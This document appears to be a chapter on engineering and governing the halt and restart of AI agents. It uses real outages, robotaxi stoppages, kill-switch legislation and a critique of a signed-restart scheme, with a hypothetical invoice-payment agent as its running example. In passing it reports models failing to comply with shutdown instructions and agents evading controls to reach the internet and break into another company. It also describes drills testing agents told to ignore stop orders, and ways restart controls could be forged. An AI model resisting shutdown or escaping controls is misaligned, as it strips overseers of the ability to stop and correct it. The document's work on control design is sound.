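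The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each five-minute refresh could produce a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack. Customers saw the first errors at 11.28 a.m., and traffic largely returned to normal at 2.30 p.m., after the engineers had restored an earlier version of the file.

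Most customers couldn't log in to their control panels either, because the login page used a Cloudflare test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. A website owner who wanted to turn off a blocking rule might not have been able to reach the setting. For the same reason, the invoice company should make sure that the finance manager can log in to the bank without going through the governance layer.

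Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks data from users, to add more emergency switches, and to review how each part of the proxy fails.

### A monitor that crashed its hosts

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. This lets it see activity across the machine and block harmful actions, but a serious error in the kernel stops the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, new detection rules caused such an error on about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

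CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. One new rule examined the 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validator had approved the rule because the validator also expected 21 inputs. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the software had never had to read it.

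A faulty rule could shut down a hospital's computers because of where Falcon ran, not because anyone had decided that it should. Falcon starts early in the boot process, so many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the crashes began, about 99% of the usual number were back online.

If a governance layer runs inside the agent's own program, a crash in the layer could stop the agent halfway through a payment. If the decision point runs separately, the enforcement point keeps running when the decision point crashes and can handle the missing reply.

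CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check that prevents the software from reading past the end of the list, and began releasing rules in stages. It also gave customers more control over when and where they install new rules.

### A safety filter that every model shares

On 27 February 2026, a new configuration for a safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models Google sells through its cloud. Certain requests made the filter fail and lose capacity, and customers received more errors than usual for one hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They restored the previous configuration and added capacity. Google said it would add compulsory checks to future releases.

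A customer who switched from one Gemini model to another during the outage would probably have seen the same errors, because both models depended on the same filter. The failure also affected Google's AI support agent, which some customers might have turned to for help. The invoice company could have the same problem if it kept a backup model without checking what that model shares with the main one.

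### Cars that stop in the road

A driverless car needs a way to stop when something goes wrong. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A car can reach this state in its own traffic lane, where it may still be in somebody's way.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, then waits for an answer. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*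 (2026).

From about 5 p.m., the cars sent far more requests than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says it suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

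The remaining cars needed someone to fetch them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 such cases, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars.

SFCTA says at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and in at least one case emergency workers waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

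Each car did roughly what its designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Asking for confirmation is sensible when one traffic light fails, but it works badly when hundreds of cars have to ask at once.

A stop can also become more harmful the longer it lasts. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes how Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026 ran out of battery power. The cars could wait safely only while their batteries lasted.

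In Wuhan, China, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026. A suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, according to Caixin Global (2026). Some taxis stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. They could open the doors, but some didn't want to step out into heavy traffic, a police officer said in a report carried by GDN Online. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the taxis, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Police had not given a more specific cause by the next day, so it is hard to judge whether fewer cars could have stopped.

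### When the queue for help overflows

A queue for human help grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If a requests arrive each minute and staff can answer c of them, then after t minutes the backlog is (a − c)t, and a new request waits (a − c)t/c minutes.

Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars, and 26 arrive. After 55 minutes, about as long as Waymo took to suspend its service, 330 cars would be waiting and the next car to ask would wait 16.5 minutes, even though requests exceeded capacity by only 30%. These rates are invented, because Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car.

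Waiting can also create more requests. A stopped car blocks the road, and the cars behind it may have to ask for help getting past.

The invoice company has the same problem with holds. If a fault sends all 200 invoices that arrive each hour to a reviewer who can check only 75, the backlog grows by 125 an hour. After four hours, 500 invoices are waiting, which is more than six hours' work even if no more arrive.

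Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director explains that the company can also tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars don't need to ask about each dark junction. The drawback is that cars will cross some junctions that a remote worker would otherwise have checked.

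Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for major failures, according to Cyprus Mail. That would preserve the individual checks, but companies would have to pay people who are seldom needed. California's regulator took a smaller step in 2026, when its staff asked for more information while considering a separate Waymo request, and Waymo submitted procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, according to CPUC (2026).

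### A car that moved to a safer place

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's January 2024 report includes a study by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the car had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

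The car was moving to reach a minimal risk condition. A car at the roadside usually endangers fewer people than one in a traffic lane, but this car was already stationary, and moving was the most dangerous thing it could do. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay stopped after similar crashes. Regulators had already withdrawn Cruise's permit to carry passengers without a driver, and the company eventually shut down the service.

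Staying put can also cause harm, as San Francisco's firefighters found two years later. No fixed rule suits both cases, because the right choice depends on what is under the car and what is behind it, and a system that has just failed or crashed may be unable to detect either.

A governance layer takes a similar risk if it cleans up pending work after a halt. Suppose the fallback program cancels 300 queued payments because somebody seems to have altered the supplier list. If the change was an update that staff forgot to register, the payments were genuine, and some suppliers will be paid late. If the bank can delay payments, the program should request that first, because a person can still reverse a delay.

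### When people switch the safeguard off

People often look for a way around a safeguard that gives frequent false alarms. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal inquiry that July that the general alarm no longer sounded automatically. Sensors still reported fire and gas to a control panel, but somebody had to sound the alarm by hand. Williams said managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. Transocean, the rig's owner, defended the arrangement as accepted maritime practice.

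His testimony shows how people can turn off a safeguard's automatic function for an understandable reason, since tired workers are also a danger on a rig. The safeguard then works only if someone in the control room reacts quickly during an explosion. His testimony doesn't show that an automatic alarm would have saved the 11 workers.

If unregistered updates to the invoice company's policy file caused a halt every working day, somebody would soon give in to the same temptation and turn off the fingerprint check. A real alteration would then go unnoticed.

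Bypassing a check can still be right in an emergency. Google ended its June outage by bypassing the faulty quota check, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. The engineers knew which check they were removing and watched the result. A bypass is more dangerous once people forget it, so it should end automatically and leave a record.

Attackers can also provoke needless halts to deny service to everybody who depends on the system.

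### Releasing policy changes in stages

Staged release limits the damage from a bad policy. Suppose the invoice company now has ten agents, each paying 200 invoices an hour, and a new policy file makes the governance layer halt. If all ten agents receive the file together, an hour's halt delays 2,000 invoices and costs €40,000. If one agent receives it an hour before the others, the halt costs €4,000.

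This works only if the fault appears during the first stage. Google released its code region by region, but the kind of policy that made it crash wasn't present during that release. Suppose the invoice company's new policy file causes a crash on one invoice in 1,000. The chance that the fault will appear in the first 200 invoices is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 3,000 invoices, which would take one agent 15 hours. It could instead test the file on 3,000 old invoices before releasing it, provided that they include the kind that triggers the crash.

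The main drawback of staging is delay. Cloudflare replaces its file every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. If the invoice company removed a thief's account from its supplier list, nine agents would keep using the old list for an hour and could pay the thief.

The company could therefore send removals to every agent at once and stage all other changes. A mistaken removal might leave a genuine supplier unpaid for an hour, which is usually cheaper than paying a thief. The fast route would also need a limit on how many suppliers one update can remove, because a file with a blank field might otherwise remove them all.

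### Returning to the last known good policy

A last known good policy is the most recent version that the layer has used successfully. Cloudflare restored normal traffic by returning to one, but its engineers took about three hours to identify the problem and replace the file. Software can do this faster by keeping the old file and alerting an engineer if a new file won't load or fails a test. A proxy that worked this way would probably have stayed up on 18 November.

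An old policy can undo recent corrections. If staff removed a thief's account this morning, going back to yesterday's file restores it. The layer should keep a separate list of removals and apply it to whichever file it uses. It should also limit how old that file can be, because a policy that is still safe to use after a day may not be safe after a month.

Restoring the last approved version of a file works better when the file is damaged than when someone has broken in. After a fingerprint mismatch, the layer could load the last approved supplier list, which contains only accounts the company approved. But if an intruder changed the new file, they may still have access to the server and could change something else, so the layer should halt until someone has found out how the file changed. Restoring the old list also can't remove a false entry that the company approved.

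### Halting a smaller part

A company can also divide its system into zones that halt separately. If each of the ten agents had its own decision point, a disk failure in one would delay 200 invoices an hour instead of 2,000. Ten decision points would have about ten times as many disk failures, so the total delay over several years might be no smaller. But the other nine agents could take over urgent payments, and the engineers would face a smaller backlog after each failure.

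Zones protect against a fault only if they don't share its cause. Service Control ran separately in each region, but every region received the same policy data within seconds. Similarly, ten decision points that read the same supplier list act as a single zone if somebody alters the list.

The halt should cover every agent that used the faulty part. A failed disk may affect only one agent, while an altered supplier list affects all ten. If the company doesn't know the cause, halting only some agents is risky, because the others may be paying a thief. The company could start by halting all ten, then release them one by one as engineers rule out shared causes.

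### Failing open when little is at stake

Google's plan to let requests through when a check fails is reasonable if a wrong approval would do little harm and somebody can correct it later. The invoice company might have a check that limits how often the agent can search the supplier database. If that check failed, the worst likely result would be a slow database, so the agent could carry on. The check on account numbers should still fail closed.

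Even a low-stakes check shouldn't stay open indefinitely. On 18 July 2025, a device that controlled part of Google's network lost its connection. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's account, in which the network failed open and at first worked normally. At 7.50 a.m., 11 minutes after engineers had identified the fault, the network's layout changed. Without working control, the network sent traffic along poor routes, which became congested and lost data.

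Failing open had given the engineers time for repairs, but it was safe only while conditions stayed the same. If the invoice company lets its search limit fail open, it should set a deadline, such as one hour, and use a separate system to monitor the database load. If the load rises sharply before the deadline, the agent should stop searching.

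## Stopping running AI agents and deciding who may restart them

At 9.18 a.m., the governance layer finds the altered policy file and halts the invoice agent. An engineer could end the agent's process within seconds, but the payments it had already sent would stay in the bank's queue, and any programs it had started might keep running. The company therefore needs a procedure that covers everything the agent has started, and someone has to decide when the agent may restart.

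### Halting the invoice agent in order

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the language model.

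For the invoice agent, a full halt could follow this order:

1. Stop new actions. The enforcement point refuses every new payment.
2. Revoke credentials. The company cancels the keys and logins that the agent uses to reach the bank and other systems.
3. Stop sub-agents, which are agents that the invoice agent has started to do part of its work.
4. Settle the payments already sent. Somebody finds out what the bank has done with each one.
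5. Record the final state.
6. Confirm that nothing is still running.

The company blocks new actions first because the enforcement point can do this immediately. If it started by revoking all the credentials and that took three minutes, the agent could make ten more payments in that time.

None of these steps should depend on the agent's cooperation. Models don't always comply with instructions to shut down, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet (Homeland Security News Wire, *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*).

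The NCSC's list for revoking credentials includes sessions that are already logged in, which may survive a password change, and access that the agent has through another account. The agency recommends giving each agent its own identity. If the invoice agent used the finance manager's login instead, revoking that login would lock the manager out of the bank just when somebody had to cancel payments. Short-lived credentials, like the short-lived permits described earlier, limit the damage if revocation fails.

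Sub-agents are easy to miss. Suppose the invoice agent has started one sub-agent to request missing purchase orders by email and another to correct suppliers' details. If each has its own credentials, both can carry on after the main agent stops. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises organisations to keep an inventory of their agents and divide them into small, separately controlled groups. Cutting the connection to the model also helps, because even a sub-agent missing from the inventory needs the model to choose its next action. A script that the sub-agent has already started can run without the model, so the company has to find and stop it separately.

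### Payments already in motion

An opinion article in Gulf News uses a similar payment agent to explain why stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system. The company's next step should depend on how far each payment has gone.

| Payment at 9.18 | If the company only ends the process | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared but not sent | The draft may disappear with the agent's memory | Save it and have a sound layer check it again |
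| Sent but not confirmed | Nobody knows whether the bank has it | Ask the bank before sending it again |
| Waiting in the bank's queue | The bank releases the money at 4 p.m. | Delay it if it dates from after the last good check |
| Paid out | The money has gone | Check it and, if it was fraudulent, ask the bank to recover it |

Payments 49 to 60 are the doubtful ones. If all twelve are still in the queue, the company has until 4 p.m. to check them.

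An unconfirmed payment may already have reached the bank. The company can avoid paying twice by giving each payment a unique reference, if the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference.

The halt also doesn't undo other changes the agent has made. If a sub-agent replaced a supplier's account number with a wrong one at 9.10, the wrong number will still be on file when the agent restarts.

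The company should freeze the process before ending it. Freezing stops the agent but keeps its memory, which may hold the only list of unconfirmed payments. An engineer can copy that list into the halt record and then end the process. The NCSC also recommends keeping transcripts of the agent's work and logs of access and network traffic in a form that nobody can alter.

### Testing the halt before it matters

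Homeland Security News Wire carries a proposal for a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any systems and have stopped all activity. The drill has to cover agents working as a team, partly because a sub-agent could restart the main agent, just as many systems restart a program that has stopped. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this.

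The invoice company could run the drill on a copy of its system with dummy payments:

- Start the agent and its sub-agents, and let them put some payments in a test queue.
- Issue a halt and measure the time until the last action by any of them.
- Try every old credential, including open sessions.
- Compare the bank's test statement with the halt record.
- Repeat the drill after instructing the agent to ignore any order to stop.

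The last run should give the same result as the first. If it doesn't, the halt depends on the agent's obedience.

The company should also keep watching for longer than the longest interval between scheduled runs. If a sub-agent runs every six hours to check for new emails, five minutes without activity is poor evidence that it has stopped.

An opinion article proposes the drill but gives no results from organisations that have tried it. The invoice company could still run it with little effort, and a failed drill would show a specific credential or program to fix.

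### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requires more than ending the process, but the Act doesn't define a safe state. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and lists backup and fail-safe plans as optional ways to achieve this.

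These duties don't apply yet. After a change to the Act in July 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that only pays companies' invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the invoice company may never have to comply.

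The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. Serious incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then have to verify this, for example through an inspection. An appeal would not suspend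 the order, and disobeying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill has no separate procedure for lifting an order once the company has fixed the problem. The company can only ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days. A company that needed two weeks to find the fault could therefore be ready to restart but have no defined way to get permission.

The order could also affect the invoice company indirectly. If the company's model supplier had to halt, the agent might stop responding halfway through a batch of payments. The halt procedure therefore has to work even when the stop comes from outside and without warning.

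Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but the draft text is dated 13 July, before that disclosure. In September, senators announced a bill with an "emergency button". IT Brew described both bills as proposals in an article written after 28 September.

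British politicians have proposed similar powers as amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, operators would have to hold regular emergency exercises, and they could resume only after reducing the risk and setting up monitoring. The American bill did not include conditions for a restart. In September, Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

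The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). The government said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. It added that companies are responsible for the safety of their products, and that it would keep studying the risks through its AI Security Institute.

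The point about other countries is correct, but it doesn't address someone using a British data centre for an attack, which supporters of the first amendment had specifically raised. A better objection may be that shutting down a data centre could cause a second emergency, because it also runs services unrelated to the dangerous system. The government's own amendment is meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates that amendment to 19 October.

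### Stops ordered by people

These powers mostly concern stops that a person orders, whereas a governance layer halts an agent itself when it can't decide reliably. The difference affects who may restart the agent. Suppose the police warn the finance manager about a gang that imitates packaging firms, and the manager stops the agent. Even if every fingerprint matches and the decision point works, the danger may not have passed. The layer should therefore never lift a stop that a person ordered. In this case, the manager or someone with authority over the manager should lift it.

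When the governance layer halts the agents, someone has to confirm that the layer is working properly again before the agents restart. The manager may be the right person to accept the business risk but may not be able to tell whether an engineer has repaired the policy engine. The company should decide before an incident who must approve each kind of restart.

OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts combines the two kinds of stop. According to Gulf News, staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so they should also pause it if nobody responds. The invoice agent would make another 100 payments in those 30 minutes, so the company would need a shorter limit for a broken fingerprint.

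*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes a way to reach a person after an automatic stop. The governance software freezes the whole session until a named person decides. If that person doesn't answer, the software tries the next person on a list. If nobody on the list answers, it suspends or ends the session. The draft also lets companies choose a setting that returns a session to normal after a timeout. In the case of the altered policy file, the agent could then restart because nobody had answered.

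A person who answers too quickly can be as dangerous as one who doesn't answer. In Sato's invented example, a manager receives 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the time spent on each decision falls from 45 seconds to under three seconds. The software then blocks further approvals for 30 minutes, but at the invoice company, another 100 invoices would arrive in that time.

### Latches, timers and gradual returns

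A latched halt lasts until a principal lifts it, but US stock exchanges reopen on a timer. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute pause. Neither pause applies at or after 3.25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

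A timed halt suits a stock market because the exchange's computers are still working. Traders use the pause to take in the news, and an auction then collects their orders and sets a new price. After a policy file has been altered, however, someone has to find and repair the fault.

Zagarella proposes a third approach, under which an agent loses freedom quickly and regains it slowly. The draft is one person's proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force hasn't adopted, and this part of it is optional. It describes three degrees of supervision for an agent's actions:

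- The agent acts alone.
- The agent drafts an action and a person confirms it.
- Nothing happens until a person authorises it.

One failed check immediately moves the agent up a level of supervision. The agent moves back down only after the share of successful checks has stayed above an upper threshold for several evaluation periods in a row. If the log of those checks is damaged, the software must count every check in it as a failure.

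The draft contradicts itself about how to respond to a single failure. Suppose that 99 of the last 100 checks succeeded, the lower threshold is 95% and the upper one is 98%. One section requires an immediate increase in supervision after the failure, but the next increases supervision only when the success rate falls below 95% and counts a 99% rate towards relaxing it. The invoice company should follow the first section, since the second could let supervision be relaxed just after an agent fails.

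The company also has to decide how many successes are enough. If a hidden fault still affects 1% of payments, the chance that 20 in a row will pass is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so 20 successes are weak evidence that the fault is gone. The chance that 300 in a row will pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One reviewer who confirms 75 payments an hour would need four hours to check 300, while 500 other invoices piled up. Three reviewers would need 80 minutes and could keep pace with new invoices.

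| Rule | What ends the restriction | When it suits the invoice agent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | A principal's decision | After someone alters the policy file | Nobody is available to decide |
| Timer | A set time, ideally followed by a test | During a short outage | The fault is still there |
| Gradual return | A run of successful checks | After a repair that may be incomplete | The checks miss the fault |

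Gradually returning the agent to working alone isn't enough by itself after a break-in, because a thief who has altered the supplier list can wait until the agent has passed 300 checks before sending a false invoice. After the 9.18 halt, a principal should confirm the repair and reset the latch before the agent restarts. The agent can then work with a person confirming its payments until enough of them have passed for it to work alone again.

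### A signed decision to restart

A latch needs a way to distinguish a principal's decision from one forged by an intruder or the agent. Fernandez proposes the Accountability Proof Block for this purpose. In this design, the software keeps a baseline, a snapshot of the conditions under which the company approved the agent, and estimates how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from it. The software may never change the baseline. If drift soon falls back below a limit, the halt is transient and the software may resume. If drift stays above the limit, the halt is persistent and only a person can resolve it.

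The block contains system evidence E, a human decision D and a signature over both:

signature = Sign(canon(E) ‖ canon(D)),

where canon puts each part into the canonical form described earlier. For the halt at 9.18, the first two parts might look like this.

| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Baseline | Hash of the approved baseline |
| Evidence | Drift | The latest estimate |
| Evidence | Time | 9.18 a.m. |
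| Evidence | Event identifier | A random identifier for this halt |
| Evidence | History | Hash of the agent's actions so far |
| Evidence | Cause | Policy hash mismatch |
| Decision | Principal | The finance manager |
| Decision | Outcome | RECALIBRATE |
| Decision | Reason | Staff updated the supplier list without registering it |
| Decision | Scope | The new list only |

The manager's signature covers both the approval to restart and the evidence for the halt, so an intruder can't attach that approval to the evidence for another halt. The software can assemble the evidence but can't sign for the manager.

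The principal has three possible outcomes:

- RESUME allows one restart within the stated scope. It would suit a damaged policy file that an engineer has restored.
- DENY permanently bars the action in question, such as paying a thief's account.
- RECALIBRATE changes the baseline, and is the only authorised way to do so once the agent is running. It would suit a legitimate update that staff forgot to register. Adding or removing a principal also requires it.

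As with the halt record, a valid signature doesn't make the evidence true. The faulty layer produces the evidence, and Fernandez's proof assumes that an attacker inside it can write any evidence they like. A corrupted layer could report a harmless database outage and obtain a genuine RESUME. Before signing, the manager therefore needs evidence from outside the layer, such as the bank's statement or a copy of the policy file.

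### A five-minute limit on a decision

Before the software acts on a block, it checks that the signature is valid, the principal is registered, and the company had not revoked the principal's key by the time stated in the evidence. It also checks that this time is recent and that no earlier block used the same event identifier.

In Fernandez's tests, "recent" meant within 300 seconds. If the clock starts when the halt occurs and a manager spends ten minutes investigating, the software would reject the manager's decision as a replay. The company could lengthen the limit, since the identifier already exposes repeated blocks. In one test, the software accepted the same block 1,000 times without the identifier check and only once with it.

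A longer limit creates another problem, because the block doesn't include the time of signing. Suppose a thief steals the manager's key and the company revokes it at 9.20. The key was still valid at the time of the 9.18 halt, so with a one-hour limit the thief could sign a decision about that halt until 10.18. The software should check whether the key is valid when the decision arrives, rather than when the halt occurred.

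### What the experiments tested

Fernandez ran ten simulations of 1,000 steps each, with a stand-in for the language model. The simulations produced 3,812 halts. The software recovered from 2,012 automatically, and signed decisions resolved the other 1,800. Fernandez presents this as evidence that every halt ends in one of these two ways.

That result follows largely from the definitions. Any halt that the software can't recover from counts as persistent, every persistent halt goes to a principal, and the simulated principal always signed. A halt sent to a real finance manager who was on a plane would have stayed unresolved. Fernandez proves a limit on how long the software takes to assemble the evidence, but not on how long a person takes to respond. The completeness claim also excludes failures such as a signing device that nobody can reach.

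A script made the decisions instead of a person, using only the drift estimate.

| Script | RESUME | DENY | RECALIBRATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter | 1,037 | 727 | 36 |

The default script resumed the agent every time, so its signatures recorded approval without any choice. The stricter script recalibrated when drift was highest, changing the standard when the agent was furthest from it, though a careful person might do the opposite. Both scripts led to the same number of halts, automatic recoveries and signed decisions. Refusing 727 restarts should have changed what happened next, so the decisions probably had no effect on the rest of the simulation.

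The halts were also far more frequent than any company would accept. If each step were a payment, the invoice company would need a signed decision every 100 seconds. The simulation tests whether the software routes halts correctly, but it provides little evidence about whether people could handle them.

In a second experiment, Fernandez attacked 200 signed blocks in nine ways, and the software detected all 1,800 attempts. Five attacks changed the evidence, two forged the signature, one replaced the principal's name and one replayed an old block. This is good evidence that the code works, although a sound signature scheme would be expected to produce this result. None of the attacks changed DENY to RESUME, the change an attacker would most want to make. The software should detect that too, because the signature covers that field.

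In a third set of tests, the software detected all 500 attempts to alter the log of decisions, including the removal of a middle entry. Fernandez didn't report a test that removed the last entry, which is harder to detect and could be the latest DENY. In another test, the registry held the wrong public key for a principal, and the software rejected all 1,000 of that principal's genuine decisions. Rejecting them is safe, but a mistake in the registry could prevent anyone from restarting the agent.

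Fernandez also measured how soon six openly available models drifted past the limit in a test designed to make them drift. Five did so after an average of 151 to 264 steps, while the largest hadn't after 500. Fernandez uses such measurements to derive a range for how long the software should wait before it classifies a halt as persistent. The minimum is three times the variation between runs, and the maximum is half the average number of steps before the limit. For the model that drifted soonest, the range is about 3 to 75 steps. At one payment per step, the invoice company could wait between 1 and 23 minutes, so the formula leaves most of the choice to the company. Waiting makes no sense for a policy file, because the fingerprint either matches or it doesn't.

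### Requiring several signatures

The basic design does not address stolen keys. A thief who has the manager's key can sign a RESUME that passes every check, and the record will show the manager as the signer. Fernandez calls the block an accountability mechanism rather than access control, but a stolen key weakens accountability too, because the signature identifies only the key and the manager can argue that somebody else used it.

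Fernandez's remedy requires valid signatures from k of n principals on the same evidence and decision. A thief with fewer than k keys can't restart the agent. In simulations that required two keys, a thief with one genuine key forged the second signature or used the same key twice, and all 2,000 attempts failed.

Requiring more signatures also makes a legitimate restart harder. Suppose the company has three principals, each with an 80% chance of answering within an hour and a 1% chance of having their key stolen in a given year. If these events are independent, the probabilities are as follows.

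| Signatures needed | Enough principals answer within an hour | A thief obtains enough keys in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 3% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| Three of three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three principals is probably the best choice for the invoice company. Fernandez suggests k = ⌈n/2⌉ + 1 for a majority, where the brackets mean rounding up, but with three principals that formula requires all three. The company would then fail to restart within the hour about half the time.

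The figures for theft are too optimistic if the principals keep their keys on the same server, since one break-in could expose all three. Even without theft, one engineer's mistake could restart the agent if the other two principals sign after reading only the engineer's summary. The company could avoid this by having the engineer confirm the policy file and the finance manager check the twelve doubtful payments with the bank.
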